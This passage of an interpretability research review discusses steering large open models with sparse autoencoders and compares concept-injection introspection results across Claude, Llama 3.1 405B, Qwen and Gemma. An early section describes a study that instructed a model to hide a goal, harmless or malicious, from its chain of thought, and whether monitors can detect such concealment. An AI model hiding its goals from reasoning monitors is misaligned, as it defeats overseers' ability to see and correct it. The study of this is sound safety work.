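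The post illustrates these claims with images and gives no quality metrics for the SAE, such as how well it reconstructs the activations. It also doesn't state which layer the activations came from or how many features the dictionary has. It reports no success rates for steering and no comparison with random directions or with a prompt that asks for the same change. The demonstration is evidence that SAE features can steer a trillion-parameter model, but not of how reliably they do so. Goodfire has released its R1 SAEs for others to check, but doesn't appear to have released any for Kimi.

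The post on Kimi doesn't mention either surprise. Steering that begins in the middle of the chain of thought would avoid the first, because the opening is already over by then. Being able to change a feature's strength during reasoning would help researchers study the second, because they could raise the strength step by step within one answer and see where the original behaviour returns.

### Later work on large mixture-of-experts models

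A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream works the same way for a mixture-of-experts model as for a dense one, because the chosen experts add their outputs to one shared vector. It can find a feature in that vector but can't show which experts contributed to it.

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* is a later example of steering at large scale without an SAE. It used 40 pairs of system prompts with a harmless goal and 40 pairs with a malicious one on MiniMax-M2.5. One prompt in each pair also told the model to keep the goal out of its chain of thought. The difference between the activations for the two prompts gives a "hiding" direction. The study recorded activations at all 62 layers with vLLM-Lens and calculated the direction separately from the first token of the chain of thought, the last token, and the average over all its tokens.

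The directions for harmless and malicious goals were similar and steered the model in nearly the same way, so the study averaged them. The model therefore seems to represent the instruction to hide something largely independently of what it is hiding. A monitor based on the averaged direction might detect concealment but probably wouldn't show whether the hidden goal is dangerous.

The names of some public SAEs suggest a larger model than the one they cover. Fudan University's "Llama Scope R1" is for the distilled 8B model, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1*. Andy Arditi's SAEs for OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, on Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page, cover the 20-billion-parameter version, not the 120-billion one. Goodfire's gpt-oss SAE is also for the smaller version.

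*Qwen-Scope* trained its SAEs for mixture-of-experts models on base versions with at most 35 billion parameters and no reasoning training. They could show whether SAEs work well on such models, but the R1 SAEs are more useful for studying how reasoning training affects a very large model, despite their missing quality figures.

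## Do results found inside Claude reappear in the largest open models?

Only Anthropic can record or change the activations of its Claude models, so outsiders usually can't check whether a mechanism found in Llama also exists in Claude. But when Anthropic publishes an experiment on Claude's activations in enough detail, anyone with the hardware can repeat it on an open model. This is the most direct test of whether results transfer between open and closed models, because both receive the same intervention and the same question. Agreement would strengthen the case for using open models as stand-ins for Claude, at least for that behaviour. A difference is harder to interpret, since it could come from size, training or a detail of the procedure.

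The best-documented case is concept injection, which tests whether a model can report an artificial change to its own activations. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) presented the result to a general audience.

### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, began with 50 random words. For each word $c$, he asked Claude to talk about it and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, on the last token before the answer. From this activation $a_c$ he subtracted the average activation for other words:

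$$v_c = a_c - \operatorname*{mean}_{c' \neq c} a_{c'}$$

He then steered Claude with $v_c$ at the same layer in a different conversation, in which a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok." The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before this question and continues through the answer.

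A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, affirmed an injected thought, named the right concept, and affirmed the thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "oceans" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Naming the concept requires no self-knowledge, because steering towards "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". Answering "yes" reveals more. The vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so the model apparently needs some internal sign that its state is unusual. Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to represent its own state as a state before reporting it, and he acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show this directly.

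Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the injection about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and at a strength of 2 or 4. The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The models often missed weak injections, while strong ones made them talk about the concept without recognising it as foreign, or produce garbled text.

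Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for these detections. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", so they don't seem to cause a general tendency to agree. He also tested whether the model might claim a detection only because doing so let it talk about the concept. He told it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

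### The attempt on Llama 3.1 405B

In 2026 an independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, which he chose as the open model closest to Claude Opus in scale and type. He expected it to succeed sometimes, but less often than Claude. In the main test he injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, as in Claude. He ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, injection strength (five levels) and prompt framing (two versions), for a total of 400. None met all four criteria. The model also gave no false positives in 80 trials without an injection.

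At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it mentioned the concept but wrote nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps". The two curves crossed at a strength of about 11 for "all caps" and somewhat lower for "love". Lindsey had found a range in which Claude could name the concept and still write normally, but a finer search around the crossover found no such range in Llama. Llama also failed in further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100.

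The researcher concluded from this, with little confidence, that the ability depends on Anthropic's particular post-training, probably the part that shapes Claude's assistant character. He considered the broader claim, that large post-trained models in general can introspect, falsified.

### How much can 400 failures rule out?

If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, all of $n$ independent trials fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 20%, 20 failures in a row would occur only about 1% of the time:

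$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

At any one setting, 0 successes out of 20 rules out only success rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a rate like Claude's, but it doesn't exclude a lower one.

Pooling all 400 trials gives a stricter limit of about 0.7%, but this assumes that every setting should work, and most don't in Claude. The 20% rate is for the best layer and strength that Lindsey found in a search, and other settings had lower rates. If only one of the five strengths suits Llama, the other 320 trials are uninformative.

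The calculation also assumes that concepts are interchangeable, but there is good evidence that they aren't. In a later study of Gemma 3 27B, the model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. If, in an extreme case, one concept in five always worked and the rest never did, the average would still be 20%, but two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time ($0.8^2$), however often the researcher repeated the trials. Using more concepts would have strengthened the test much more than adding trials for the same two.

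The choice of concepts also weakens the comparison with Claude. "All caps" comes from an example that Lindsey picked by hand, and neither "all caps" nor "love" is among the 50 words his 20% figure is based on.

The researcher listed three limitations: he used only two concepts, he ran an 8-bit version of Llama because he couldn't afford to run the full-precision model, and his injection code, vLLM-Lens, may differ from Anthropic's internal tools. The 8-bit weights are probably not the main problem, because in tests on small models, 8-bit rounding left most features and steering directions nearly unchanged.

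### The same model at an earlier layer

A larger study of the same Llama model, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), suggests that the attempt looked in the wrong place. They tested Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 821 concepts, including all 50 of Lindsey's words. They injected each concept at several strengths and at layers from 20 to 90.

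With injection at layer 30, 31.7% of Llama's coherent answers reported an injected thought, and 12.9% also named the right concept. The detection rate was lowest at layer 70, at 4.3%, and correct naming was lowest at layer 80, at 0.7%. There were no false positives in 50 trials. Layer 30, the best layer tested, is about a quarter of the way through the network, while the unsuccessful attempt covered layers 70 to 100. Llama's answers also became much less coherent at late layers, which is consistent with the nonsense in that attempt.

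Even a success rate of 0.7% would be compatible with the null result, because all 400 trials would fail about 6% of the time at that rate. The expected rate was probably lower still, because Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent answers and accepted closely related words as correct.

For the same reasons, their 12.9% isn't directly comparable with Claude's 20%. They also didn't require the model to say it had detected a concept before naming it, so it is unclear how often Llama would meet Lindsey's four criteria at layer 30. A direct comparison would test his 50 words at that layer and score the responses by his criteria. The null result does show that the relative depth that works best in Claude can't be assumed to work in Llama.

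### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen and Llama detect an anomaly but not its content. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever concept was injected. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "rain" for "snow".

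Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- **Priming.** The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected word. At layer 40 of Llama, correct naming more than doubled, from 8.1% to 17.4%, while detection rose only from 28.7% to 36.5%. Without an injection, the odd reply alone never led the model to claim one.
- **Stopping the injection before the answer.** In Qwen, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.
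- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. The right ones often came later, after about 43 words on average with injection at layer 35.

The simplest reading is that the model detects early that something is unusual, then produces a word. That word is a default such as "apple" unless continued steering pushes the model towards the injected concept.

Some of Claude's behaviour fits this account. The negative of a concept vector has no clear meaning, but injecting it worked about as well as injecting the vector itself. The words Claude then named had no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects Claude made them up. In a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, "apple" was one of the two most common words in false alarms. But Lindsey didn't report Claude's results with the injection stopped before the answer, and only Anthropic can run that test.

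Part of the detection rate in the open models may also come from the wording of the question. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing. At many layers, it said yes about as often as when it was asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at the same setting, so a tendency to accept strange claims seems to explain only part of the effect. Lederman and Mahowald argued in an earlier version of their paper that the models had direct access to their own states, but they lost confidence in this after finding that a longer prompt also lowered detection when the question was about the model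 itself.

### A possible circuit in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this introspective ability in Google's Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, which suggests that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's training. Lindsey advised the team, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it used openly available models and published code.

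The team traced detection in Gemma to two groups of MLP features. "Gate" features push the model to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress the gates, and when enough of them are active, the model no longer answers "no" by default.

Patching supports this account. Restoring the top 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them had much effect, so the explanation of their role is less precise. Nobody has yet shown that Llama 405B or Claude has the same circuit.

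Two of the findings agree with what Lindsey saw in Claude. One is that base models can't reliably detect injections. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Similarly, none of the Claude base models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it falsely reported them. In OLMo, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not after training to imitate good answers.

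The other concerns refusals. Some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse, though a few such versions also gave many false alarms. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction linked to refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose sharply. The table gives results at the best layer for each measure, except that the Gemma rows use a single setting and the null result covers all 400 trials.

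| Model | Study | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2026 attempt with two concepts | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
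| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The studies use different scoring methods, so small differences between rows mean little. But the last two rows are comparable, and they show that a model can do badly on the test while having much of the underlying ability. This could also explain a low score in Llama. Anthropic's training isn't necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it.

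### Introspection, or a loss of confidence?

*Introspection or entropy*, a 2026 blog post, offers a simpler explanation for why models report injected thoughts, based on 14 open models that include Mistral 123B and Qwen 235B. It proposes that an injection makes the model less certain of any strong answer, so a firm "no" to the question about injected thoughts drifts towards "yes". Once the model has said yes, the injected vector, which is still active, makes it name the concept.

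If this is right, comparing how often models say "yes" could be misleading. Let $s$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", so that the probability of "yes" rather than "no" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose an injection raises $s$ by 4 on every question. A question that starts at $s = -3$ goes from 5% to 73%. "Is the Earth flat?" might start at $s = -10$ and go from 0.005% to 0.25%. A researcher who counted answers, as Lindsey's experiment did for its controls, would record no change on that question.

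The author therefore compared the change in $s$ on the detection question with the change on factual questions. Averaged over the 14 models, the difference was 0.01, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.16. For individual models, it ranged from 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. In another test, he asked the models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched.

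The second result doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would also fail to distinguish oceans from masquerades. The disagreement is about whether any specific detection occurs. Lederman and Mahowald found that on factual questions, injections mostly left the balance between "yes" and "no" unchanged or moved it towards "no" in the intermediate layers of Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B. On the introspection question, the balance in those layers moved strongly towards "yes", even in trials where the model ultimately answered "no". A general loss of confidence should have affected both kinds of question similarly.

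The blog post's reverse test also gave mixed results. The author asked, "Was this a control trial?", to which a model that noticed the injection should answer "no". Mistral 123B moved towards "no" on this question and towards "yes" on factual questions. Qwen 235B moved towards "no" on both.

Loss of confidence may explain more of the apparent detection in small models than in large ones. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards answering "yes" fully accounts for apparent detection in the small open models it tested, but cautions that larger models may differ.

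### Removing the injection before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems with a stricter design in *Latent Introspection*. They steered a model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking the model about the steering. Anything the model reports about it must then come from the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens. In a comment on *Introspection or entropy*, a member of the team objected that that paper's tests left the steering on, which adds noise and makes the model name the concept even without introspection.

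The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. By default, the probability that it answered "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included an explanation of how a language model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. With other prompts, the model also often picked the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. It was nearly always right about "programming" and never right about "cats" or "bread".

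Two larger models gave less consistent results. Accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Without the explanatory text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The same text that helped both Qwen models made Llama do worse than chance. A single prompt can therefore make a large open model look capable or incapable, which is another reason to treat one failed replication as weak evidence. In all three models, the signal was weaker in the output than in late intermediate layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in Llama 405B, but nobody has tested whether gates like Gemma's cause it.

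Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that even this design doesn't establish that the models know someone changed their activations, because the injected information could persist and influence an answer without the model recognising it as foreign. They cite work by Singh and others in which models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the text. A model that detects anything unusual, in the text or in its activations, would behave the same way.

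### Other tools from Claude

Two newer tools for reading activations, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, could provide a second test of whether findings from Claude transfer to large open models. Neuronpedia has sections for both, but its page for Llama 3.3 70B lists only Goodfire's SAE and a tool for viewing attention heads, so it has no results from either method to compare with Claude's.
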